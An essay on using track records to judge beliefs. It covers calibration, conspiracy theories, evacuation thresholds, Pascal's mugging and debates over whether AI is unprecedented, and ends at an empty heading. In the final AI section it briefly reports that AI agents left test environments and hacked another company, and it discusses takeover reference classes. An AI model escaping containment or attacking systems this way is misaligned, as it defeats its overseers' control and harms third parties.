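*Calibrationism* is the view that people's confidence should match how reliable they can expect to be. If pilots at Aisha's altitude are right 60 percent of the time, she should be 60 percent confident. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, asks which conclusion she should be 60 percent confident in. Suppose Aisha has concluded that she has enough fuel, but the gauges show that she doesn't. She could be 60 percent confident that she has enough fuel, because that is her conclusion, or 60 percent confident that she doesn't, because that is what the gauges support.

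The first version makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose a woman has an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins, at least in the morning after coffee. One such morning, she sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and decides that the next flip will be tails. If her confidence only has to match her record, this belief is rational.

Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz defend a version of the second answer, Evidential Calibration. It avoids excusing bad reasoning, but Schoenfield finds it hard to motivate. If a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees, we should be 50 percent confident that the temperature is 53 degrees, not 50 percent confident of whatever the temperature really is. Evidential Calibration also asks the pilot to act on what the gauges support when she has reason to think she can't work that out.

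A similar rule can even correct the same error twice. A mother gives her child an 80 percent chance of winning a dance competition, then learns that her estimates for her children always run 20 points too high. She infers that the evidence supports 60 percent. If she then follows the rule and goes 20 points below whatever the evidence supports, she ends up at 40 percent.

Schoenfield suggests keeping the first version as advice about how to reason, rather than as a theory of what the evidence supports. The coin-watcher has then followed good advice about how far to trust her conclusions, but her evidence still doesn't support her belief about the next flip. Ye (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, tries instead to repair the theory. Ye argues that the repaired version, Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism, avoids the traditional view's difficulties.

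The philosopher Brian Weatherson suspects that calibrationists rely on a screening-off claim of their own. If J is the fact that a reader judged the argument sound, they seem to assume that P(H | J) = P(H | J, E), so that once she has reached a verdict, the evidence E behind it no longer matters. This is almost the reverse of the advocate's mistake. The assumption may be nearly right for a pilot alone in a cockpit, who has only her own reading of the gauges, but it fits a published argument poorly because other people can still check the evidence.

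Simple calibration also leaves out the base rate. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, explores treating a person's reasoning like the reading of an instrument. If p is the probability of the claim beforehand, and r is the chance that the instrument reads correctly whichever answer is true, then after a positive reading the probability is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

When r is one half, this equals p. So a pilot who was 80 percent confident about her fuel before she looked at the gauges should return to 80 percent, not 50, when she learns of the hypoxia.

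The same formula gives the 8 percent in the table, with p at 1 percent and r at 90 percent. That reader is right about 90 percent of all the claims in the class, mostly because she rejects so many false ones. But only 8 percent of the claims she accepts are true. Someone who says "I'm usually right about these things" may be describing their accuracy across all claims, when a listener needs to know how often the claims they accept are true.

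Schoenfield also explains why the usual Bayesian account has trouble with higher-order evidence. Before take-off, the pilot would agree that the gauges screen off the hypoxia, meaning that, given the readings, the state of her brain has no bearing on the fuel. If she applied that opinion in the air, she would ignore the warning. The usual account assumes that she already knew what every possible reading would mean, but a real pilot has to work it out.

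Treating the pilot's reasoning as an instrument that detects what it is rational to believe doesn't fix this, because, as Schoenfield shows, it leads to a contradiction. The pilot would have to start out undecided about whether the gauges support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. But someone undecided about that shouldn't become confident of the conclusion from the gauges alone. So the gauges alone don't support it, and her reasoning is wrong whenever it leads her to think they do.

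Schoenfield's own sketch of a solution separates the opinion the pilot could give at once from the one she would reach after thinking. In forming the immediate opinion, the pilot treats the result of her thinking as an expert's report, and she stops relying on it when she learns that she may be short of oxygen. Schoenfield doesn't offer this as a finished theory, but it fits the problem of track records well. Direct evidence makes a warning about the person assessing it irrelevant only if that person has fully grasped what the evidence means. Everyone else has only the result of trying to grasp it, and the warning bears on how far to trust that result.

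### An argument cannot vouch for itself

Aisha might answer the warning by saying that she has enough fuel, that she concluded she has enough fuel, and that her reasoning must therefore be working. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen tries to say exactly what is wrong with this reply. In his main example, a reliable source tells Alicia that exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. Alicia works out that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla, and she is 99 percent confident of it. Then she learns that someone has given her a drug that makes people get about 30 percent of such conclusions wrong, however clear-headed they feel. She lowers her confidence to about 70 percent.

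Her reasoning was correct, but she can't use it to show that the drug had no effect on her. According to Christensen's *independence principle*, she should set aside the direct support that the two statements give the conclusion, and base her final confidence on how likely the conclusion is to be true given that someone in her situation reached it.

A person may still use facts about her reasoning. Christensen imagines two friends who disagree about how to split a restaurant bill. Normally each should lose some confidence. But if one knows that the other is bad at sums involving sevens, and the bill has three sevens, he can give the disagreement less weight. He can do this without assuming that his own answer is correct, because he is relying on a fact about the sum.

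A reason for doubt can also apply to one step of an argument and not another. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor uses a single blood test to rule out two diseases, one by simple inspection and the other by complex statistics. She then learns she has taken a drug that impairs only statistical thinking. She can stay confident in ruling out the first disease, but not the second.

A claim to be an exception breaks the principle when it relies on the argument whose reliability is in doubt. Suppose an inventor has designed a machine to run forever without fuel. If he says that it differs from the failed machines because his calculations show it will work, he is assuming that his calculations are reliable, and every earlier inventor could have said the same. If he says that two engineers who expected it to fail have measured its output for a year, his reason doesn't depend on his calculations.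 A useful test is whether someone who thought the conclusion false could still accept the reason for making an exception.

A claim about causes may or may not be independent of the forecast it supports. A fund manager may argue that a boom won't end in a crash because earlier crashes came from heavy borrowing, and investors have borrowed little this time. If she takes the amount of borrowing from public accounts, her reason is independent of her forecast, though it may still be a bad reason. But if investors have borrowed heavily, and she calls the debts safe because prices will keep rising, she is assuming the forecast she is trying to defend.

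The principle allows people to trust themselves before they have proved that they are reliable. Christensen finds it plausible that people are entitled to some trust in their own thinking by default. A poor record among similar arguments is a reason to reduce that trust, but merely lacking a record is not.

The right response is harder to determine when the same weakness affects both a judgment and the assessment of it. Christensen describes Isaac, who is sure that his president is a habitual liar but knows that he loathes the man. Isaac's loathing may distort both his view of the president and his view of how well he can judge him. Christensen has no formula for this. Inventors and fund managers have the same difficulty when they decide whether their own case is an exception, which is a good reason to let someone with nothing at stake decide.

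### A philosopher's own record

In *Worrisome Skepticism about Philosophy*, the philosopher Bryan Frances considers his own track record. He reports that over two decades in the profession, whenever he put a substantive argument to several experts, at least some raised a serious objection that he couldn't answer. He often found the gaps himself a few years later. He estimates that experts with enough time would find such problems in at least 90 percent of his future arguments. He therefore has good evidence that the argument he is working on now has a serious problem, even if he has no idea what it is.

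Frances thinks many experienced philosophers are in the same position, and that those who keep believing their theses are usually being unreasonable. His argument doesn't depend on anyone disagreeing with them, because a philosopher working alone on an island could reach the same conclusion by rereading her old notebooks.

A person can reasonably keep a belief despite an objection she can't answer if her other evidence for it is strong enough. Many people have failed to spot the hidden division by zero in a trick "proof" that 1 equals 2, and they were right to go on believing that 1 does not equal 2. Frances accepts this, but doubts that philosophers often have evidence that strong. He also considers a philosopher who has usually answered objections in the end. Her record would help her, because it is a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on her latest argument. But Frances doubts that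 many philosophers have such a record, since the hardest objection to answer is usually that a rival theory does just as well.

The record Frances describes consists of unanswered objections, not false conclusions. It supports suspending judgment about a thesis much more than believing the opposite, because the opposite usually faces unanswered objections too. His 90 percent figure is also an estimate from memory, and a modest person may remember his defeats better than his successes. His argument is itself a substantive piece of philosophy, so by his own estimate it probably has a serious flaw. He says he aims only to set out the problem, which is about as much as he can claim if his argument is right.

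He notes that many philosophers respond by making their claims conditional. Someone who can't refute the view that propositions don't exist may stop asserting a theory of their structure and claim only that if propositions exist, they have that structure. Anyone whose arguments tend to fail at a particular premise can likewise make the conclusion conditional on that premise. The conditional claim is less exciting, but past failures of that premise no longer count against it.

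### Conspiracy theories, as a class or one by one

Philosophers have debated the use of track records most explicitly when discussing conspiracy theories. *Generalism* is the view that theories of the same kind may be judged partly as a class, while *particularism* is the view that each must be judged on its own evidence. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor introduced the terms in 2010, and most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories now call themselves particularists.

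Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, splits particularism into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that the right assessment of any conspiracy theory depends on the evidence for and against it. Harris accepts this and knows of no philosopher who denies it. The strong claim adds that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class. Harris rejects this because the overwhelming majority of past conspiracy theories have been false, and he sees little reason to think that today's are true more often. He models this argument on the pessimistic induction about scientific theories, but thinks it works better for conspiracy theories, because science may be getting closer to the truth. He concludes that people should give a conspiracy theory a low probability before they look at its details, and be willing to raise it if the evidence is good enough.

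He defines a conspiracy theory as one that alleges a conspiracy and conflicts with the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities, the people with the appropriate credentials and positions. He leaves open whether those people are reliable so that the definition doesn't settle the question in advance. A theory can stop being a conspiracy theory when the authorities come to accept it, as happened with the allegation that the US National Security Agency was spying on Americans on a large scale. Anyone counting successes under this definition therefore has to use each theory's status when it was first proposed.

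Harris argues from the large number of theories but gives no count. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, some people connected it with Hillary Clinton. Believers in QAnon, a theory about a secret struggle within the American government, found a coded message in the 17 flags behind Donald Trump at his farewell address, because Q is the 17th letter of the alphabet. They have variously held that Joe Biden has been replaced by a hologram, a clone and the actor James Woods.

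Counting the theories separately somewhat overstates the case. At most one of those three stories about Biden could be true, so at least two were bound to fail. That is a fair reason to give any one detailed story a low probability, but a weaker reason to doubt a broad allegation, such as that a company has hidden the results of a safety test, because many different sets of details would make the allegation true.

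Harris's second argument is that fitting the evidence does little to support a conspiracy theory. Defenders can explain away almost any awkward fact by treating the experts who point it out as part of the plot, so most false conspiracy theories fit the evidence about as well as true ones would. In terms of Bayes' rule, a good fit has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This answers the claim that direct evidence screens off the record, at least when the direct evidence is only that the theory seems to fit the facts.

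It is sometimes reasonable to dismiss a critic because of what one already believes. Christensen discusses an example from Andrew Moon in which Boris has a friend, Cho, whom he knows to be reliable. Cho tells him that Peggy is at a party, and that if she is, Quinn can't be trusted about where Peggy is. When Quinn, a stranger, says that Peggy isn't there, Boris can reasonably ignore him because he has independent grounds for trusting Cho. A conspiracy theorist who dismisses experts as accomplices usually has only the theory itself as grounds for doing so, which violates the independence principle.

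Harris considers the objection that preposterous theories shouldn't discredit sensible ones. He replies that people can tell the two apart only by looking at the details, and that his low probability applies before they look. This is true but limits his argument, since anyone who has heard a theory in a sentence or two already knows some of its details. They should then use the record of theories with similar details, if there is one.

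Another objection is that authorities may be unreliable, as many were in the Soviet Union. Harris answers that historians and other authorities established this, so the objection relies on some authorities to discredit others. He also thinks imperfect experts can be a good guide to what not to believe. Nutrition scientists often change their minds, but a diet they reject is still probably a bad one. His reply works where experts are the best available judges of a question, but it doesn't help much when the experts are accused of lying and nobody else can inspect their evidence.

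Particularists also worry that suspicion of conspiracy theories helps real conspirators escape detection. Harris replies that this effect wouldn't make the theories more probable, and that people can investigate a claim they think unlikely.

The philosopher M R. X. Dentith, a leading particularist, defines a conspiracy theory much more broadly, as any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause. The accepted account of the Watergate break-in is then a conspiracy theory, and so is the accepted account of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Al Qaeda members planned in secret. A class that includes cases like these has a far better record than Harris's class.

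Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, complain that either side can win by choosing a definition. Some conspiracy theories are obviously true under a broad definition, while all are obviously unfounded if being unfounded is part of the definition. They propose separating the dispute about the word from the dispute about whether the bad theories share flaws. On the second question, they divide people into "lumpers", who look for general patterns, and "splitters", who focus on differences between cases, with many positions in between.

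Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that particularists argue for their definitions rather than just stipulating them. Someone who wants to find out whether belief in conspiracy theories is irrational shouldn't begin by defining the theories as irrational. They also point out that some particularists, including David Coady and Kurtis Hagen, define conspiracy theories by their conflict with an official account. That definition is close to Harris's, yet Coady and Hagen deny that it justifies a dismissive attitude. The dispute therefore can't be entirely about definitions, though Boudry and Napolitano are right that much of it is.

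Smaller categories might be more useful than either definition. Dentith examined features that make some conspiracy theories look suspicious, and concludes that they don't justify suspicion of conspiracy theories in general, because some suspicious-looking theories turned out to be true. But a feature can be useful evidence without being infallible. If 2 percent of theories in which every critic is an accomplice are true, compared with 20 percent of other conspiracy theories, a reader has good reason to ask which kind she is dealing with. Nobody seems to have counted, so we don't yet have base rates for these categories.

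Particularists can fairly say that the generalism Harris defends is too weak to justify dismissing a theory once there is serious evidence for it. Suppose 1 percent of the theories in his class are true, and someone produces evidence that is 1,000 times more likely to exist if a particular theory is true than if it is false. That evidence raises the theory's probability from 1 percent to 91 percent. But a low starting probability does justify disbelieving a theory supported only by a good story, and strong particularists have no good answer to that.

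A person who had heard only rumours of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency had some reason to doubt the details, because many rumours about secret programmes are false. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for the agency as a contractor, gave journalists a large number of its internal documents. False rumours very rarely come with evidence like that, so anyone who still cited the poor record of conspiracy theories against the allegation was making a mistake.

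## Acting when the rule is usually right but exceptions are costly

A person can think a warning is probably wrong and still have good reason to act on it, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. A poor track record is a reason to doubt a warning, but whether to act on it also depends on how much harm would come from wrongly ignoring it or wrongly heeding it.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, give an example in which people agree on the probability but disagree about what to do. Suppose a volcano has a 5 percent chance of producing a pyroclastic flow, a fast-moving cloud of hot gas and rock. A volcanologist may not want to call for an evacuation because she would probably be wrong in public, while someone who lives on the slope may find a 5 percent risk intolerable.

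### A threshold for taking precautions

Let P be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent the whole loss. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't take it loses L with probability P, which comes to P × L on average. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice, on average, when C is less than P × L, or

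P > C / L

If flood barriers cost £200 and a flood would do £20,000 of damage, the barriers are worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 1 percent. If a precaution prevents only part of the loss, the calculation should include only that part.

Marzocchi and Woo apply the rule to Vesuvius. They put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros per person and the value of a life at 800,000 euros or more. They base the value of a life on a scheme that offered families near the volcano 30,000 euros to move away, or about 8,600 euros a person. A long-term resident has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied paying about 860,000 euros for each life saved. A single flow would reach only 10 to 20 percent of the surrounding area, and they assume that an evacuation would save the lives of one in ten of those who left if the volcano erupted. The threshold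 is then 8,000 / (0.1 × 800,000), or 10 percent. Officials would be right to evacuate at that probability, even though no eruption would follow nine times out of ten.

For Auckland, which stands on a volcanic field, Wild et al. (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, calculated evacuation thresholds between about 0.3 and 2 percent, depending on the length of the evacuation and the value assigned to a life. These look much lower than the Vesuvius figure mainly because they are for the chance that an eruption hits a particular place. Calculated the same way, the Vesuvius threshold would be about 1 percent.

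### Rules that are almost always right

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, imagines a security guard at a pillow shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking and does his crossword. His rule that a noise is never a robber is right 99.9 percent of the time. Alexander objects that the shop could replace him with a rock labeled "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS". The owner already knew that robberies were rare and hired a guard for the exceptions, and the guard's rule fails on every one of them.

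In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. She appoints experts to watch for subtle signs, such as a change in the colour of the lava. The honest ones sometimes raise false alarms, and she punishes them. Others secretly consult a rock with "The volcano is not erupting" written on it, and she promotes them for being right. After 500 years, only experts who use the rock are left, and they are still reassuring her successor when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

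Suppose the honest experts' sign has a likelihood ratio of 20. It raises the odds of an eruption from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2 percent. If an evacuation costs 1 percent of what an unexpected eruption would destroy, the queen should evacuate whenever the sign appears, even though about 98 percent of these alarms will be false.

Suppose the sign appears before 80 percent of eruptions and in 4 percent of quiet years, which gives the same ratio. The table shows the average loss over 100,000 years under each policy she could follow, counting the loss from one unexpected eruption as 1.

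| Policy | Years in which the decision proves wrong | Cost of evacuations | Loss from eruptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never evacuate | 0.1% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Evacuate when the sign appears | 4% | 41 | 20 | 61 |
| Evacuate every year | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A policy of never evacuating is wrong about one fortieth as often as watching for the sign, but it leads to losses over 60 percent greater. If the queen chose advisers by how often they are right, she would end up with the worse policy.

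The honest experts would also have a terrible track record. They would raise about 20 alarms in 500 years, and there is a 67 percent chance that all 20 would be false. But 20 false alarms are weak evidence against a sign if 98 percent of its alarms should be false even when it works. If the queen was at first 90 percent sure that the sign worked, and gave the other 10 percent to its being worthless, she should still be 86 percent sure after the 20 failures. The chance of an eruption after the next alarm would fall only from 1.8 percent to 1.7 percent, which is still above her threshold.

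Alexander's second claim is that such rules create false agreement. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that a danger is unreal may become 99.999 percent sure after several experts agree with him. That increase is justified only if the experts would be about 100 times as likely to agree with him if the danger were unreal as if it were real. If they are all relying on the same rule he started from, he has counted one piece of evidence several times and should have stayed at 99.9 percent. Alexander suspects that experts fall back on these rules partly because being wrong where a rock would have been right is more humiliating than missing something everyone else missed.

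### What the simple rule gets right

*Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander, defends the rock as a reminder. A guard who thought every noise had a 50 percent chance of being a robber would do his job better with the rock on his desk, as long as he still got up when he heard things being smashed. Mowshowitz thinks the best forecasters need a similar reminder not to get overexcited about strange ideas.

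Zvi also thinks ignoring a warning is often the right decision. One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin, and who misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. Zvi estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in 40 years. If she missed three cancers, two of them treatable, that would be one preventable death for every 80,000 patients. At £100 a test, testing everyone would cost £8 million for each life saved, before counting the harm from unnecessary treatment. This is a good argument against testing everyone, but it doesn't defend the doctor as well, because she could have tested only the patients with worrying symptoms.

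Alexander also describes a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes. Zvi replies that the town may be right to let its ships sail if other forecasters' warnings mean only a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, but would be wrong to do so at 20 percent. The threshold gives the same answer in both cases if keeping the ships in port costs, say, 5 percent of what a hurricane would destroy. He adds that the calculation looks very different for a danger that could kill everyone, such as an engineered plague or an unsafe AI.

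Zvi doubts that many of these rules are right 99.9 percent of the time. "Your perpetual motion machine does not work" is always right, because such machines are physically impossible. But a sceptic who immediately dismisses every unconventional Covid treatment may be right only 90 percent of the time. Zvi exaggerates when he says the first big surprise would make the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts no change "explode". One miss in 1,000 forecasts gives an average score of 0.001. A logarithmic score would explode, because it penalises false certainty without limit.

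Zvi is less worried than Alexander about false agreement. He thinks people who know a rule is very accurate should expect experts to agree with it, so they should learn little from that agreement. With a weaker rule, right perhaps 90 percent of the time, he would still gain some confidence from the experts' agreement, because it suggests he has chosen the right reference class.

He thinks the simple rule does the most damage through incentives. The queen asked for warnings and punished people for giving them, so eventually nobody gave any. He suggests that she have others judge whether a warning was reasonable when the expert gave it, and reward it if so. She could also set up three departments that don't talk to each other, or secretly leave something strange-smelling by the volcano and see who reports it. She should also work out how often alarms should occur and become suspicious if they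 stop. With the sign described above, honest experts would raise an alarm about every 25 years, and the chance of a century without one would be less than 2 percent.

Lifeguards had to check on swimmers every 15 to 30 seconds, and a former lifeguard who commented on Zvi's post estimated that someone was drowning in about 1 in 100,000 of those checks. A lifeguard who always assumed that everyone was fine would have been right 99.999 percent of the time but would have let children drown.

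### False alarms and their audience

The threshold treats each alarm separately, but a false alarm may make people less willing to respond to the next one. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel tested this in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2024). They had 2,000 people in the United Kingdom play a game for real money. In each of ten seasons, players received 500 points and a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if the chance was 60 percent or more. They then decided how much to pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, and another saw forecasts that often exaggerated the danger. The second group had false alarms in 48 percent of seasons, compared with 13 percent for the first. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast.

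Among players who received a warning in that last season, those who had seen accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and those who had seen many false alarms offered 305. The effect is real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Players in both groups still offered more when the stated probability was higher. The design is strong because the researchers effectively assigned people to forecasts at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. But the game lasted about ten minutes, and even in the false-alarm group about 42 percent of warnings came true. The queen's subjects, who would see 98 percent of alarms fail, might lose patience much sooner.

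Evidence from real disasters is mixed. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people who had recently experienced severe weather. About three quarters of American tornado warnings in the preceding years had been false alarms, and people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. But *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship in the southeastern United States.

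People can also stop responding to good warnings. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study responses to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly to shelter in the first months of the war but responded much less later, even where the alerts were more informative. The researchers attribute the decline to fatigue and estimate that a sustained response would have prevented 8 to 15 percent of the civilian casualties in the later period.

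Forecasters can limit the damage from false alarms by stating the probability of the event. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, Bolton and Katok (2018) report an experiment with students in which false alarms reduced trust in flat recommendations more than trust in stated probabilities. An expert who says "there is a 2 percent chance of an eruption, and that is enough to leave" has not been proved wrong if the volcano does not erupt.

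### Precautions that do harm

C has to include the full cost of a precaution. Wild et al. point out that their calculation omits the stress of an evacuation and much of the wider economic damage. In the queen's case, suppose that road accidents and the loss of unattended livestock add another 1 percent of what an eruption would destroy to C. Her threshold rises to 2 percent, so the sign, which gives a probability slightly below that, no longer justifies the precaution.

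The experiments in *Warnings can backfire* (2026) support the prediction that a warning alone can lead people to try something risky, such as clicking on a dangerous link, that they probably would not have thought of otherwise.

A precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Volcanic unrest in Guadeloupe in 1976 and at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, in the 1980s ended without an eruption, but Wild et al. note that evacuation may still have been justified by what people knew at the time.

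### Losses that anyone can invent

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows, so a person who is free to name any loss can apparently justify any precaution. In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) illustrates the problem with an unarmed mugger who claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more. In Yudkowsky's earlier version, which gave the problem its name, the mugger threatens an enormous number of deaths instead.

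One reply is that the probability should fall as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal begins by reasoning this way, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general rule that would reduce the probability in proportion to the number of people someone claims to be able to affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this penalty might also apply to claims probable enough to deserve attention. Another reply is that refusing might bring an equally vast reward, perhaps from a stranger who prizes caution. If Pascal has no more reason to expect the mugger's reward than the stranger's, the two possibilities cancel out. Refusing on principle to give in to threats would deal with Yudkowsky's mugger but not with Bostrom's, who offers a reward.

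None of these replies has ended the debate. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will change it, so nobody can dismiss him by saying that magic does not exist.

A small probability alone does not make an argument a mugging. As the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, people vote in elections although one vote is very unlikely to change the result. They can estimate that chance from the size of the electorate and the closeness of the polls, just as the queen's 2 percent comes from the volcano's history and the record of the sign. Pascal said one in 10 quadrillion only because he was reluctant to say zero. He could as easily have said one in 10 quintillion, which would have made the same offer worth a tenth of a day.

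## The claim that AI breaks the historical pattern

Informed people put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI anywhere from about 1 to 50 percent. *But AI is Different*, an EA Forum post (AgentMa, 2026), attributes this spread to a single claim, that AI will be so unlike anything before it that no precedent applies.

Sceptics point out that people have controlled coerced populations, such as slaves, for thousands of years. The usual reply is that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) would be stronger and more alien. Sceptics also say that AI systems have not begun runaway self-improvement because progress depends on scarce computing power. Others reply that a more advanced system would find a way round the shortage. AgentMa complains that anyone can dismiss any such historical comparison by imagining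 a future system powerful enough to be an exception.

The argument has three premises:

1. The case for catastrophe depends on the claim that AI is different.
2. People derive that claim from the concept of intelligence, so no observation can refute it.
3. Arguments of this kind have a poor record of predicting the world.

AgentMa concludes that people assume the exception claim with far more confidence than it deserves.

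### Testing the premises

The case for catastrophe requires AI to differ from earlier technologies, since none of them killed everyone, but it can also appeal to precedent. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk from AI that surpasses people, including species that became much more intelligent than the species around them. Estimates of the share of other species that such a species drives to extinction ranged from zero to 67 percent, with a weighted average of about 7 percent. A dangerous superintelligence would therefore be fairly ordinary among newly dominant species, even though it would be an exception among machines. Freitas-Groff warns that extinctions in nature may have quite different causes from those brought about by AI. Still, sceptics who cite coerced populations are also comparing AI with living agents, and the record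 of those populations includes the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew their masters.

Nobody can test a claim about superintelligence before one exists, but the claim may have consequences that people can test sooner. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) recommends looking for such consequences in any philosophical argument about AI. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI was impossible because a formal system can't recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with a weaker prediction, that self-reference will cause problems that programmers must deal with. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would get round any obstacle could predict that less advanced systems will sometimes get round obstacles their developers trusted. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents'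 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 AI agents left OpenAI's test environments and hacked another company.

An advocate who counts this as evidence must accept that years without such an incident would have been evidence against their view, though perhaps only weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, if seeing something raises a probability, failing to see it must lower it. AgentMa's complaint is fair against anyone who treats every escape as confirmation but every well-behaved system as irrelevant.

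The third premise has the least support, because AgentMa doesn't count how many arguments of this kind have failed. AgentMa instead quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution. The factions argued over questions such as whether Russia was unique, but none of them foresaw how much economic development would depend on entrepreneurs and dispersed knowledge. AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. These are good reasons for humility, but explaining an event can be harder than predicting it. In the 1990s many people correctly expected the internet to spread, yet economists still disagree about how much it added to output. Lucas and others have also used conceptual arguments to reach the opposite conclusion about AI, so a poor record for such arguments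 would count against some of the sceptics too.

In a reply under the post, Vivek S accepts that earlier technologies are a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but considers them a worse guide to whether AI will automate all human intellectual work, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so than electricity or television had. For a question like whether people will lose power to AI, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking, though it can easily go wrong in either direction.

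Luci, a commenter on the Substack page of *But AI is Different*, claims to be an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the matter. Luci points out that if AI is unprecedented, nobody can be confident that it belongs with coerced populations or past technology panics, and infers that such wide uncertainty favours caution. Whether it does depends on what would be lost by being cautious, but the first point is sound, because putting AI in a reference class requires as much justification as taking it out.

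### How technologies spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer such a justification in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity, computers and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. (In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.)

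"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity showed up clearly in productivity figures. Even with better dynamos, factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

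Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Safety concerns slow progress further. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whom doctors have overlooked. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn from crashes.

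This is a much better use of history than a list of old panics, because it includes a cause and a reason to think that cause still operates. People and organisations change slowly, and a cleverer AI model doesn't automatically speed them up. The argument would weaken if AI systems began to reorganise companies, or if new companies built around AI replaced the old ones. The figures on working hours are from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how much people use AI now.

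The essay's argument applies less well to the risk of losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so slow adoption would leave time to deal with them. But the agents that hacked another company in 2026 did so during a test, so an AI system can cause some kinds of harm before it is widely adopted.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is wrong, just as a taste for drama wouldn't make predictions of disaster wrong.

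In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan developed their position further with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinions by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously and ask which bottlenecks could be removed. Clinical trials, for example, would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster, but that might change if regulators accepted more testing by computer simulation.

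Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which is the basis of many forecasts of explosive progress. They doubt that the usual evidence shows this is close, because most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. On this view, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research project was worth doing. The reviewers' verdict applies only to the agents tested, but Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise as models improve. Their scepticism could therefore be proved wrong, which is what AgentMa wanted to be true of the other side's claims.

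### False alarms about AI

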